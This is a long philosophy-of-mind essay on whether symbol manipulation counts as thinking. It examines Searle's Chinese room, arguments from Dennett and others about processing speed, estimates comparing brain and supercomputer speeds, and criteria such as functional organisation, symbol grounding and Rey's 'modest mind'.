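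The example shows that symbols can have physical effects, but not that the machine knows anything about trees. Searle has a better argument for doubting that it does. Suppose the man in the room gets bored and treats the Chinese characters as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Searle concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own. One might doubt that a long conversation in Chinese could be read as a sensible game of chess, except by a scheme made up afterwards to fit. But if being open to several readings is a problem for the room, it is a problem at any speed, because working faster wouldn't rule any of them out.

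Searle is also right that nobody has a theory of understanding that could be used to calculate how fast the man would have to work, as physicists can calculate how fast a magnet would have to move to produce visible light. Nor does any theory give a reason to think his speed matters.

### Dennett on fast thinking

Dennett gives speed a more important role. He distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, Searle's, is that no program by itself could produce mental states that are about things, as a brain does. Dennett rejects this as incoherent. The second is that no digital computer could be programmed to match a brain in controlling the swift, intelligent behaviour of a normal human being. Dennett doesn't insist that this is true, but he says it would be foolish to bet against it, because computers might be too slow.

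Dennett approaches the point through *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that such beings were impossible because intelligence needs a richly connected brain, and even five points on a flat surface can't all be connected to one another without wires crossing. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at a crossing, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore have any connections, but it would be slower because signals would have to wait at the crossings.

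Dennett says that a creature that can't work out what is going on around it in time to protect itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He concludes that only something three-dimensional could control behaviour like ours. He then applies the same reasoning to computers that do one thing at a time. They can in principle compute whatever any other computer can, but they take too long to recognise patterns, search memory and do similar tasks, so a mind like ours probably needs hardware that does many things at once.

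His last step is much more speculative. Perhaps large molecules inside each neuron compute when it should fire. An electronic model of the neuron might then be too slow, because its components would be bigger and slower than the molecules they represented, and only a brain made of living tissue would be fast enough. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told Dennett that this couldn't work, because the molecules' tiny effects would take so long to spread and grow that the neuron would lose the time it had gained. Dennett admits that the argument is inconclusive and probably hopeless, but he was still prepared to bet that anything as clever in real time as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain controlling it. Language models have since made that bet look worse, at least for conversation.

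The main argument doesn't depend on the biology. Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one built from beer cans and string and a million times slower. They compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. In the half second a thrown ball takes to arrive, the fast machine can do what takes the slow one nearly six days. Dennett says that for this reason alone we may call the fast machine "literally a mind" and refuse to call the slow one a mind.

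He qualifies this by saying that what matters is how fast the machine is relative to the events it has to deal with, and that speed has no mysterious effect once it passes a critical level. If everything that mattered in the world happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. Slowing down the outside world, if that made sense, would help the beer-can machine as much as speeding up the machine would.

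Dennett's view differs from the speed version of the threshold claim. Both of his machines run the right program, and he never suggests that speed would make the wrong one think. A calculator that did a trillion sums a second would still only be doing arithmetic. His view is a version of the restricted claim that also requires the program to run fast enough to keep up with the world.

It is less clear why the slow machine should not have a mind. If the fast machine can answer a question in two seconds, the slow one will give the same answer in 23 days. That is too slow for conversation, but people could still correspond with it by letter. A proof that takes the fast machine an hour will take the slow one 114 years, but it will be just as valid. Dennett's argument applies to tasks with deadlines, such as catching balls and avoiding predators, but much thinking has no deadline.

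Dennett's other views also seem to favour the slow machine. Anyone who takes the intentional stance towards the beer cans and waits long enough will predict their answers correctly, and for Dennett that is all there is to having beliefs. He also says that if real computers turned out to be too slow to act as intelligent beings in our world, this would not undermine a claim by AI researchers to have discovered the essence of mentality. It would be a practical disappointment, like being unable to build a gall bladder out of atoms. But if the essence of mentality lies in the program, the slow machine has it too. Dennett calls "mind" an honorific, which suggests that he is partly deciding which systems deserve the name.

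### Slow minds and fast aliens

Maudlin points out that slowing a computer's clock doesn't change what it computes. A machine might run one cycle every thousand years and take billions of years to finish. Between cycles it might even spend 999 years in pieces, with its parts scattered, until somebody put it back together. If running a certain program is enough for a certain conscious experience, that experience must accompany even this process. Maudlin finds this exceedingly odd but can't see how to turn the oddness into a rational objection.

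The Stanford Encyclopedia treats Maudlin's remark as a disagreement with Dennett, and in spirit it is. But the remark is about consciousness, and it assumes that running the right program is sufficient for it, which Maudlin later rejects because of his own argument about the Olympia machine. He has shown that a person who believes a program is sufficient for a mind has no good reason to make an exception for slow machines, but not that a very slow machine could think.

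The gaps in the process are perhaps the hardest part to accept, since it is difficult to see how a toothache could continue while the machine was in pieces. Interruptions are less of a problem for thinking. A woman can fall asleep halfway through a crossword and finish it in the morning, and the break doesn't make her solution any less intelligent.

The encyclopedia adds its own example. Suppose we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do. A reply that took us two seconds would seem to them to take more than half an hour. They might well call us stupid, but their speed wouldn't show that we had never understood our own languages. The entry also notes that Searle's argument was about understanding, not quick-wittedness.

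Dennett could accept all this, since human beings are fast enough for the world they live in. But suppose the aliens stay and rebuild the world so that everything important happens at their pace. Doors shut before we can reach them, and speakers finish before we have heard the first syllable. We would be in the position of the beer-can machine. If keeping up with our surroundings were necessary for having a mind, we would have lost our minds, although nothing in our heads had changed. It is much more natural to say that we still had minds but could no longer look after ourselves.

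Ned Block had already defended slow minds in his 1978 paper "Troubles with Functionalism", where he imagines the people of China contacting one another to play the part of the neurons in a brain. In the passage reprinted as *The China Brain*, he says it is hard to see why such a system's time scale should matter. We might meet intelligent beings who seemed almost motionless until time-lapse film showed them talking to each other. They might be saying that they could make sense of us only by watching us in slow motion. Block considers it crudely behaviouristic to attach any importance to time scale. Dennett would partly accept being called behaviouristic, because he thinks science has nothing to explain about a mind beyond what observers could in principle detect. But with time-lapse film, observers could detect what Block's creatures were doing.

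At the other extreme, thinking might not need any time at all. In *timeless flow of consciousness*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2020) imagines a computer made of perfectly rigid gears that mesh perfectly. Every gear moves at the same moment, so a single turn of a crank could carry out all the computation of a human life. Some states would still explain others, but none would come before another. Pruss infers that either computational theories of mind are false, or years of conscious experience could go by without any real time passing. He then wonders whether he has confused real time with external time, since the time that the subject experiences might be just as real. Nobody could build the machine, because a push takes time to travel through any material, so no gears are perfectly rigid. The case is a difficulty mainly for theories of conscious experience, which seems to flow, since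 it is less obvious that understanding a sentence has to.

### Slowing everything at once

Dennett wasn't sure it made sense to slow down the outside world. If everything in the universe slowed by the same factor, every clock would slow too, and this might be no different from nothing having changed. A simulation avoids the problem because there is a clock outside it. If a computer simulated a town, including the brain of a woman who lives there, an engineer could slow the computer by a factor of a million, so that one second in the town took nearly twelve days. Searle would say the woman understands nothing at either speed, so the example is for people who think she understands things at full speed.

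Nothing changes for the woman. When a neighbour throws her a ball, her simulated brain goes through the same number of steps before she catches it, and her watch ticks the same number of times. She gives the same answers to the same questions, and neither she nor her neighbours could detect what the engineer did by any test. If her understanding depended on the computer's speed in our time, she would have lost it, and neither she nor anyone else in the town could have noticed.

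Now suppose the engineer returns the town to full speed and slows only the woman. When she is twice as slow as her neighbours, she drops most of the balls they throw. When she is ten times as slow, people find it painful to talk to her. When she is a thousand times as slow, she can still play chess by post, though a move that used to take her five minutes takes three and a half days. Each task has its own deadline, so she loses these abilities at different speeds, and there is no single speed at which her intelligence disappears. It is also hard to find a speed at which she stops knowing the rules of chess.

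But slowness might affect understanding indirectly. Pinker holds that symbols in the brain stand for things partly because those things trigger them through the senses, and Dretske's account of meaning requires a similar connection. To a woman whose brain had always run a million times slower than her neighbours' brains, a dog running past would seem to be in view for a few millionths of a second. She would never see it, so no dog would ever bring the word "dog" to her mind. If meaning requires such contact, she might have thoughts about trees and glaciers but none about dogs. Slow-motion films would provide that contact without making her think any faster, because they would show her dogs at a pace she could follow.

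The man in the Chinese room doesn't even have this difficulty, because his questions are written down and can wait. He would be much too slow to give an urgent warning in Chinese, such as that there is a fire. But if the room doesn't understand the question it has been working on for 32 million years, nobody has shown that its slowness is the reason.

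## What human processing speed is, and which machines match it

Anyone who says that symbol manipulation becomes thinking once it is fast enough has to say how fast that is. Human speed is the obvious threshold, but a person has several speeds, and the one we choose determines which machines pass. A good typist produces about 10 bits of information a second. Each neuron in her cortex fires a few times a second, and all her neurons together may send one another 10¹⁵ signals a second.

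### Ten bits a second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so choosing among eight equally likely options takes three bits. Psychologists began measuring human performance in bits in the early 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how William Hick timed people choosing between different numbers of options and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of options. Each doubling of the options, which adds one bit, therefore added the same amount of time. This suggests that people process such choices at a constant rate.

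In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) concluded from a collection of measurements that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. For example, an expert typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, so how hard the typist presses a key doesn't count.

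Slow fingers don't seem to explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of nearly 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

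The figure of 10 bits a second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's survey includes rates of 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, found a rate of 3 to 4 bits a second for the mental processes that select and prioritise information. The result also depends on the level of description. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second if one counts sounds, but about 13 if one counts words.

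Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had ignored the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher" rate. He found their argument convincing for conscious tasks. He and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

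Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how both sides could be right. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube may make only a few decisions a second about which face to turn, while her nerves and muscles carry out each turn with great precision. The low figure describes the decisions and omits most of this physical work. Jiang adds that the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head. If that stream exists, its speed is still unknown.

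An older objection is that people have no fixed capacity of this kind. Shannon's theory of information, from which the units come, explains how fast a channel can carry long, cleverly coded messages, but people in Hick's experiment responded to one signal at a time. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* reports the psychologist Laming's conclusion that explaining reaction times by a channel's limited capacity "will not wash". If he is right, bits per second still describe how well someone does a particular task, but they don't measure a speed limit built into her mind.

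A person's senses transmit information far faster than she makes decisions. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, or about 1.6 billion bits a second for the whole eye. That is more than 100 million times the rate at which she acts.

### From one neuron to a whole brain

The firing rate of a single neuron is much easier to measure, but we can infer little about the whole brain from it. Neurons in the cortex fire a few times a second on average. At about two bits per spike, the figure Zheng and Meister use, one neuron transmits roughly 10 bits a second, as much as the typist. If the exact timing of spikes matters, the limit is higher. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) calculates that timing precise to a few milliseconds would allow up to ten bits per spike.

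Electronic parts passed this speed long ago. Turing wrote in 1950 that the parts of computers corresponding to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He thought this margin could cover losses of speed elsewhere, so he saw programming as the main problem.

Turing's comparison is correct for the parts, but a machine with faster parts can still be slower overall. The Manchester computer had roughly 4,000 valves, the glass tubes that did the work of transistors, while a brain has about 86 billion neurons. If we crudely treat each valve as a neuron that is a thousand times faster, the brain still does about 20,000 times as much per second as the computer.

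To estimate the speed of a whole brain, one can multiply the number of its connections by the rate at which signals cross them:

1. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, according to *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness*.
2. Suppose that each neuron fires between 1 and 10 times a second, and that every spike reaches all the synapses through which the neuron sends signals.
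3. Count each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one operation.

The result is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate of 10¹⁵, which Dennett quoted in 1987, is in the middle of this range.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used a different method in 1998. He estimated that a robot would need about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and movement as well as a human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied the two numbers to get 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina, which nobody has shown.

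In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's processing speed by several methods. One was to count the spikes arriving at synapses and allow between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations for each, because nobody knows how much of what happens at a synapse matters. This gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. After comparing the methods, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

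Even that range depends on ignoring most of the brain's chemistry. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* counts molecules, rather than synapses, as computing units. With 10¹¹ cells and at least 10⁷ such units in each, a brain would have at least 10¹⁸ units, and its operations per second would also depend on how fast each one works. Dennett had a similar worry that Sejnowski's figure might be far too low. But a molecule can help keep a cell alive without contributing to thought, so counting them all probably gives much too high a figure.

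Counting signals at synapses may also miss some of the brain's work. Cone cells, for example, send signals by continuously varying their voltage, not by spikes. A count of arriving spikes also leaves out the way synapses change as a person learns. But some of the activity in the count may be unnecessary for any particular task.

More importantly for the threshold claim, the method doesn't measure what the signals do. Even in a brain, more operations a second don't always mean more thinking. During a generalised epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire rapidly and in step, and the number of signals a second can go up while the person is unconscious and unable to think.

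The estimates for behaviour and for the whole brain are compatible, but the gap between them is puzzling. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second to produce 10 bits of behaviour uses 10¹⁴ operations per bit. Meister told The Transmitter that no useful theory explains why the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, needs its roughly one billion neurons.

### Calculators, chips and supercomputers

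A machine's speed means little unless the precision of its numbers is also given. Engineers usually count floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers that may be very large, very small or fractional. Chips can do many more of these operations a second on shorter numbers, which are less precise. A 64-bit number is precise to about 16 decimal digits, whereas a 4-bit number can have only 16 different values.

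The fastest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers is LineShine, in Shenzhen, China. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it kept first place on the November 2026 list with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 64-bit numbers in HPL, a test that involves solving an enormous set of equations. It reached only about a hundredth of that speed in HPCG, a test that moves more data and is closer to much scientific work. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) gives its speed with a mixture of high and low precision as 7.92 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

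Our example of a current AI chip is the AMD MI355X. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, an American supercomputer with just over 4,000 of these chips, and gives its speed at three levels of precision. We divided those speeds by 4,000 to get the table's figures for one chip. For the pocket calculator, we used the earlier assumption of 1,000 additions a second.

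| System | Operations a second | What counts as an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | 10³ (assumed) | adding two whole numbers |
| AMD MI355X | about 8 × 10¹³ | 64-bit arithmetic |
| AMD MI355X | about 5 × 10¹⁵ at most | 8-bit arithmetic |
| AMD MI355X | about 10¹⁶ at most | 4-bit arithmetic |
| LineShine, HPCG test | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 64-bit arithmetic |
| LineShine, HPL test | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 64-bit arithmetic |
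| LineShine, mixed-precision test | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ | high- and low-precision arithmetic |
| Human brain, Moravec | 10¹⁴ | computer instructions |
| Human brain, Sejnowski | 10¹⁵ | operations of the brain |
| Human brain, Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | floating-point arithmetic |

Whether a single chip is faster than a brain therefore depends on the precision of its arithmetic. On Sejnowski's estimate, the MI355X is about 12 times slower than a brain when it uses 64-bit numbers, but up to five times faster when it uses 8-bit ones. The lower precision is probably the fairer comparison, since Zheng and Meister cite an estimate that a synapse's strength has about 32 distinguishable levels, or five bits.

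### Who passes the threshold

Suppose first that the threshold is 10 bits a second. We can measure a calculator the same way we measured the typist. If it adds two random numbers of up to seven digits, the answer carries about 24 bits. A calculator that took a second for each sum would be more than twice as fast as the typist. One that did 1,000 sums a second would reach 24,000 bits a second, far above the highest rates in Zheng and Meister's survey.

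The numbers entered into the calculator completely determine its answer, just as the manuscript determines what the typist should type. The objection that the calculator adds no information of its own would therefore apply to the typist too. Keying in the numbers takes a person several seconds, but that delay isn't part of the calculator's processing time.

So a threshold based on human behaviour lets in the calculator, which it was supposed to exclude. A threshold based on the rate of the senses would exclude the calculator but admit a video camera. An ordinary 4K camera recording 60 frames a second at 24 bits per pixel produces about 12 billion bits a second before compression, several times as much as both eyes together.

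The defender will probably prefer the whole-brain estimates, which do exclude the calculator. Sejnowski's figure would put the threshold at 10¹⁵ operations a second, but almost any large scientific computer is that fast. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that even the slowest machine on the latest list performs 2.857 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the HPL test.

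Suppose LineShine is forecasting the weather. The program divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and repeatedly calculates how the air in each will change, based on the temperature, pressure and wind in the boxes around it. Programs like this run well below a machine's HPL speed. But even at its HPCG speed, LineShine would be 22 times as fast as Sejnowski's estimate for the brain, so if speed were enough for thinking, it would be thinking as it ran the forecast.

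The weather program is a better counterexample than a heap of separate calculators because its steps all belong to one task and affect one another. In 1987, Dennett gave the weather as an example of something that even the fastest supercomputers couldn't simulate accurately and fast enough to be useful. Weather services now do this every day, well enough to publish the results, but nobody has concluded that their computers think.

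A defender might accept that LineShine is thinking about the weather, because the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson was certainly thinking when he worked out a forecast by hand during the First World War. But Richardson needed weeks to calculate a change over six hours, so if the computer thinks because it does what he did, its speed is irrelevant. LineShine would also be just as fast if it were adding 1 to a trillion different numbers, which is the kind of work a calculator does.

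Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If it were 10¹⁷ operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, LineShine would be too slow at its HPCG speed, but five of these machines sharing the forecast would be fast enough if they worked together without much loss. Existing hardware can now reach even 10²¹. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the two largest AI data centres have computing power equal to about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, which makes about 2 × 10²¹ in all. A threshold above that might exclude every existing computer, but on most of the estimates it would also exclude every human being.

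A test that requires 10 bits a second would also exclude some people who think. Zheng and Meister mention a brain implant that lets a paralysed person write by imagining the movements of handwriting. It produces 90 characters a minute, or about 1.5 bits a second, yet nobody doubts that the person using it thinks. A defender of the test could reply that only her output is slow and that her brain runs at the normal speed.

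That reply doesn't work for a brain that is itself slow. The simulated woman who ran a thousand times slower than her neighbours could still play chess by post. She would act on only a hundredth of a bit a second, and if an ordinary brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, hers would perform 10¹². She falls short of human speed by both measures, while the calculator reaches it by the first and the weather computer by both.

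### Speed as a sign of what is feasible

A more sensible use for these numbers is to estimate roughly when human-level performance might become feasible. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a machine with that speed might be able to do what people do, provided somebody found the right program. A machine a million times slower probably couldn't do it in a reasonable time.

Sejnowski's estimate was quite a good guide to hardware. Dennett reported that it was 100,000 times the speed of the parallel computers of 1987, and that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold five times in the previous 35 years. At that pace, five more tenfold drops would have taken until about 2022. Sejnowski doubted that electronics could reach that speed and thought optical computers might be necessary, but electronic chips now exceed his figure at low precision. Moravec expected cheap machines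 to match the brain in the 2020s. *Minding the gap*, which uses a much larger count of molecules, predicts that a brain will be emulated around 2040.

But this feasibility claim is that a fast enough machine could run *some* program that performs as well as a person, whereas the threshold claim is that such a machine thinks whatever program it runs. An aeroplane of a given weight needs an engine of a certain power, so engineers could tell roughly when powered flight was becoming possible, but a tractor with the same engine doesn't fly. Like Newell and Simon's hypothesis, the feasibility claim is only about performance, so even Searle could accept it.

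Processing speed isn't a very precise guide even to performance. The Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos first reached 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, but no program that existed then could have made it hold a normal conversation. Language models that can do so came more than a decade later, after people had developed new designs, training methods and faster chips. Turing was right that programming would be the main difficulty, though he was probably too optimistic in thinking that the machines of 1950 were already fast enough.

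## Which kinds of symbol manipulation could count

If neither amount nor speed turns symbol manipulation into thinking, anyone who believes that some of it is thinking has to say which kind. The main proposed criteria are the system's internal organisation, whether it has several mental abilities that work together, and how its symbols connect with the world. The philosopher Georges Rey combines elements of all three.

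### The organisation of a known thinker

Functionalists look for the right kind of symbol manipulation in how a system's parts affect one another. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, calls this pattern the system's functional organisation. He later required the same sort of pattern for implementing a program, but here it must be described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a person, that probably means describing the brain neuron by neuron.

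Chalmers argues that if a person is conscious, anything with the same detailed organisation has exactly the same kind of experiences, even if it is made of silicon chips. Suppose he is wrong, and a silicon copy of a woman's brain would experience nothing. Surgeons could then turn her brain into such a copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every signal just as the neuron did, until only chips remained. The organisation of her brain would stay the same throughout, so her behaviour would never change, but her experience would have to disappear along the way.

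Her visual experience might vanish all at once. Replacing a single neuron could then wipe out her whole field of vision, and the surgeons could turn it off and on by swapping the neuron for the chip and back. Chalmers knows of no law of nature with sudden jumps like that.

The woman's experience might instead fade gradually. Halfway through the operations, she is at a basketball game, talking about the players' bright red shirts, but she experiences only a dull pink. She complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. Her reasoning is sound, but she is wrong about everything she is experiencing. Chalmers accepts that this is logically possible but considers it very unlikely, so he concludes that the silicon copy is probably conscious. He denies that this is a version of the heap paradox, because he accepts that experience could fade by degrees and objects only to what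 the halfway stage would be like.

He adds a second argument that the copy's experiences would also be of the same kind as the woman's. Suppose the copy would see blue where the woman sees red. The surgeons could give her a silicon duplicate of a small part of her brain, with a switch to change between the duplicate and the original neurons. If the material made a big enough difference, flipping the switch would change the colour she saw. But she would notice nothing, even if they flipped it repeatedly and she paid close attention, because the rest of her brain would carry on as before.

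In Searle's version of the gradual replacement, a patient whose neurons are being replaced with chips realises that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. She knows what she is experiencing but has lost control of what she says. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could make up this horrified realisation. Her remaining neurons are doing what they would have done if she could still see normally, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips are producing the new belief.

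This is a good reply, but the argument is about experience and works less well for thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn considered a patient who keeps talking as usual while the chips spread, but eventually stops meaning anything by her words. The woman at the basketball game is a strange case because her beliefs are intact but her experience isn't. If her beliefs faded too, she would no longer be a rational person who was wrong about herself, so that absurdity would disappear. But Searle can't make much use of this, because he links understanding closely with consciousness. If Chalmers is right that she stays fully conscious, it would be odd for Searle to say that she no longer understands anything.

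Chalmers extends the argument to the Chinese room. Instead of chips, the surgeons could use tiny people who pass signals to one another. One person could then gradually take over the others' jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until that person did all the work. He argues that if the marks on paper still affected one another in the pattern of the original brain, the system would still have experiences, though the person doing the work wouldn't share them. Searle had considered a similar case, in which the man in the room opens and closes valves in water pipes connected like the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. Chalmers answers that it seems just as surprising that a mass of neurons should be conscious.

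If Chalmers's principle is true, computers still might never qualify. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to have the necessary organisation.

The bigger limitation is that the principle only covers copies of things that already think. It implies that a perfect copy of a cat's brain would have whatever experiences the cat has, but we can't use it to decide whether a calculator has any, because a calculator isn't a copy of any known thinker. Chalmers acknowledges that we would still like to know what sort of organisation gives rise to experience. A functionalist who wants to exclude calculators has to explain what sort gives rise to thought.

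### Several abilities that work together

One answer is that a system thinks only if it has several mental abilities and each can use what the others produce. When a woman reads that a shop closes at six, she can work out whether she has time to get there, decide to run, and later explain to a friend why she left in a hurry. Her phone can add, play chess and find the shop on a map, but the chess program doesn't use the map.

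This requirement excludes calculators and thermostats but admits cats, which remember where they have seen a mouse and go back to look for it. Hauser objected that nobody has said how many abilities are necessary, which ones, or why.

If the only effect of reading the sign was that the woman's legs started moving, it would be hard to say that she believed anything about closing times. Part of what makes it a belief is that she can use it in many different ways. There may be no exact number of abilities required, just as there is no exact number of grains in a heap.

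It is harder to say which abilities count. A computer's operating system consists of dozens of programs that constantly use one another's results to manage its memory, screen and network connection. Few people would call these mental abilities, but the requirement doesn't explain why not. Answering that they have nothing to do with thinking is circular, because the requirement was supposed to explain what thinking is.

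Block's table of conversations raises a further problem, because it has many abilities if we judge by its replies but only one, looking up entries, if we judge by how it produces them.

### Symbols tied to the world

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, or heard about them from people who have. The man in the Chinese room has only shapes on paper. Some of Searle's critics therefore give the robot reply: they accept that the room understands nothing, but think that a computer could understand if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs.

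Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but nobody has told him so. He follows the rules as before and still understands nothing. He also argues that anyone who says the computer needs causal relations with the outside world before it can understand has conceded that understanding isn't just manipulating symbols.

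The American philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted in 1980 that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thought Searle was wrong to conclude from the robot example that every connection between a robot's symbols and the world would fail. A man sitting in the robot's head may be the wrong sort of connection. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were.

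In 1991 Fodor offered a different argument, that the man in the room isn't running the program at all, because in a real computer one symbol directly causes the next, with no person in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received. Fodor's later argument seems too strong, because it suggests that a clerk who follows the rules for binary addition with a pencil isn't carrying them out. His earlier argument is better because it exposes a gap in Searle's reasoning, although it doesn't describe a connection that would work.

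Harnad (1990) points out in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* that any symbol system can, by definition, be read as meaning something in a consistent way. So the fact that a computer's messages make sense to us is no evidence that they mean anything to the computer. Reading more of its messages won't help, because we interpret those in the same way, so something outside the symbols has to settle what they mean.

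Harnad's solution is that symbols must be "grounded", which requires a causal connection to the things they stand for. A robot with symbols grounded like ours could use its senses to recognise, handle, name and describe real objects as well as a person can. Harnad calls the test for this the Total Turing Test. He thinks grounding is necessary for thinking, as being in the air is for flying, but accepts that it might not be sufficient.

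Plugging a camera into a computer wouldn't satisfy him. He expects a grounded robot to rely mostly on non-symbolic processes, such as gradually transforming the pattern of light from the camera. If he is right, the robot could think, but symbol manipulation would be a small part of how it thought. He also holds that a simulated environment can provide only simulated grounding, so the woman in the simulated town wouldn't be thinking. Chalmers would disagree if the simulation reproduced the causal organisation of a brain.

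If a connection with the world is enough for thinking, a thermostat seems to qualify, since unlike a calculator it senses the temperature of a room and acts to change it. Harnad says that a thermostat has no mind, and his requirement of human skill in recognising and describing things excludes it. But if every thinker had to meet that requirement, a cat wouldn't think either, since it can't name or describe anything. Harnad could say that the Total Turing Test is only for machines said to have minds like ours, and that a cat needs only enough skill to recognise the things it thinks about. But a thermostat can recognise cold, so this weaker requirement may not exclude it. The cat probably differs from the thermostat in the range of things it can do with what it senses, which brings back the requirement of several connected abilities.

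Perhaps contact with the world determines what a thought is about, but not whether there is a thought. In 1981 Hilary Putnam considered a brain in a vat, kept alive and connected to a computer that feeds it signals as if from a body and its surroundings. He argued that the brain's word "brain" wouldn't refer to brains, because it had never had any contact with them. But it might still think in a language that sounds like English. A critic of the robot reply could likewise say that a computer with no senses lacks thoughts about hamburgers but may still have thoughts of some other kind.

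### Crane's middle view

The philosopher Tim Crane accepts part of Searle's argument and part of the robot reply. In *The Mechanical Mind*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he says that Searle begs the question by simply denying that thinking is formal symbol manipulation, though he believes the denial is correct. In his view, the room can't understand Chinese as it stands, but if the outside world could affect it, meaning "might begin to get a foothold". Crane adds that "this concedes that thinking cannot be simply symbol manipulation".

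He supports this by imagining that the man memorises the rules and then goes to live among Chinese people. The man would probably soon realise what the symbols meant. That is plausible, but he would be learning Chinese as any foreigner does, with a mind he already has. It doesn't follow that a program connected to a camera would learn what the symbols meant.

Crane's concession leaves room for a version of the restricted claim. A real banknote and a perfect forgery consist of the same paper and ink, and only their origins make one of them money. Yet the central bank doesn't add anything extra to the paper to make it money. Similarly, a robot might have nothing but symbol manipulation between its camera and its motors, and that manipulation might count as thinking because of how the camera and motors connect it with the world. The restricted claim survives if the right kind of symbol manipulation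 can mean symbol manipulation with the right surroundings. Crane rules out the idea that the program makes something a thinker wherever it runs.

### Rey's modest mind

Rey describes a system he calls "a modest mind". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it perceives things, draws conclusions by deduction and by generalising from experience, and makes decisions based on its goals and its representations of the world. It can also use a natural language such as Chinese, by translating sentences into its own internal symbols and back again. These symbols represent the world as being a certain way, so they can be true or false.

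Rey chose these conditions because we would have to explain such a system's behaviour the way we explain a person's. Suppose a robot rolls into the kitchen because it wants to recharge its battery and believes there is a socket there. If it sees somebody block the socket, it goes to the bedroom instead. We can predict this if we know what it wants and believes. A calculator has no goals, so we can't explain why it displays 5 in the same way.

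Rey doesn't think passing the Turing test is enough for thinking, and he denies that understanding a language could consist of looking up replies in a manual. He complains that Searle treats functionalism as if it were only about a system's inputs and outputs, when it is also about how the system gets from one to the other. Rey's conditions therefore exclude Block's table of conversations, which has no goals and draws no conclusions.

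A programmer could try to meet the conditions just by labelling one part of the program "beliefs" and another "goals". Harnad complains of something similar in a program, discussed by the computer scientist Michael Dyer, that supposedly understands counting. Its parts have names such as "knowledge" and "concepts", but Harnad points out that these names are just more interpretation by people. Rey would answer that the names don't matter. A symbol represents a socket because sockets cause it through the robot's senses, and because it helps guide the robot to sockets.

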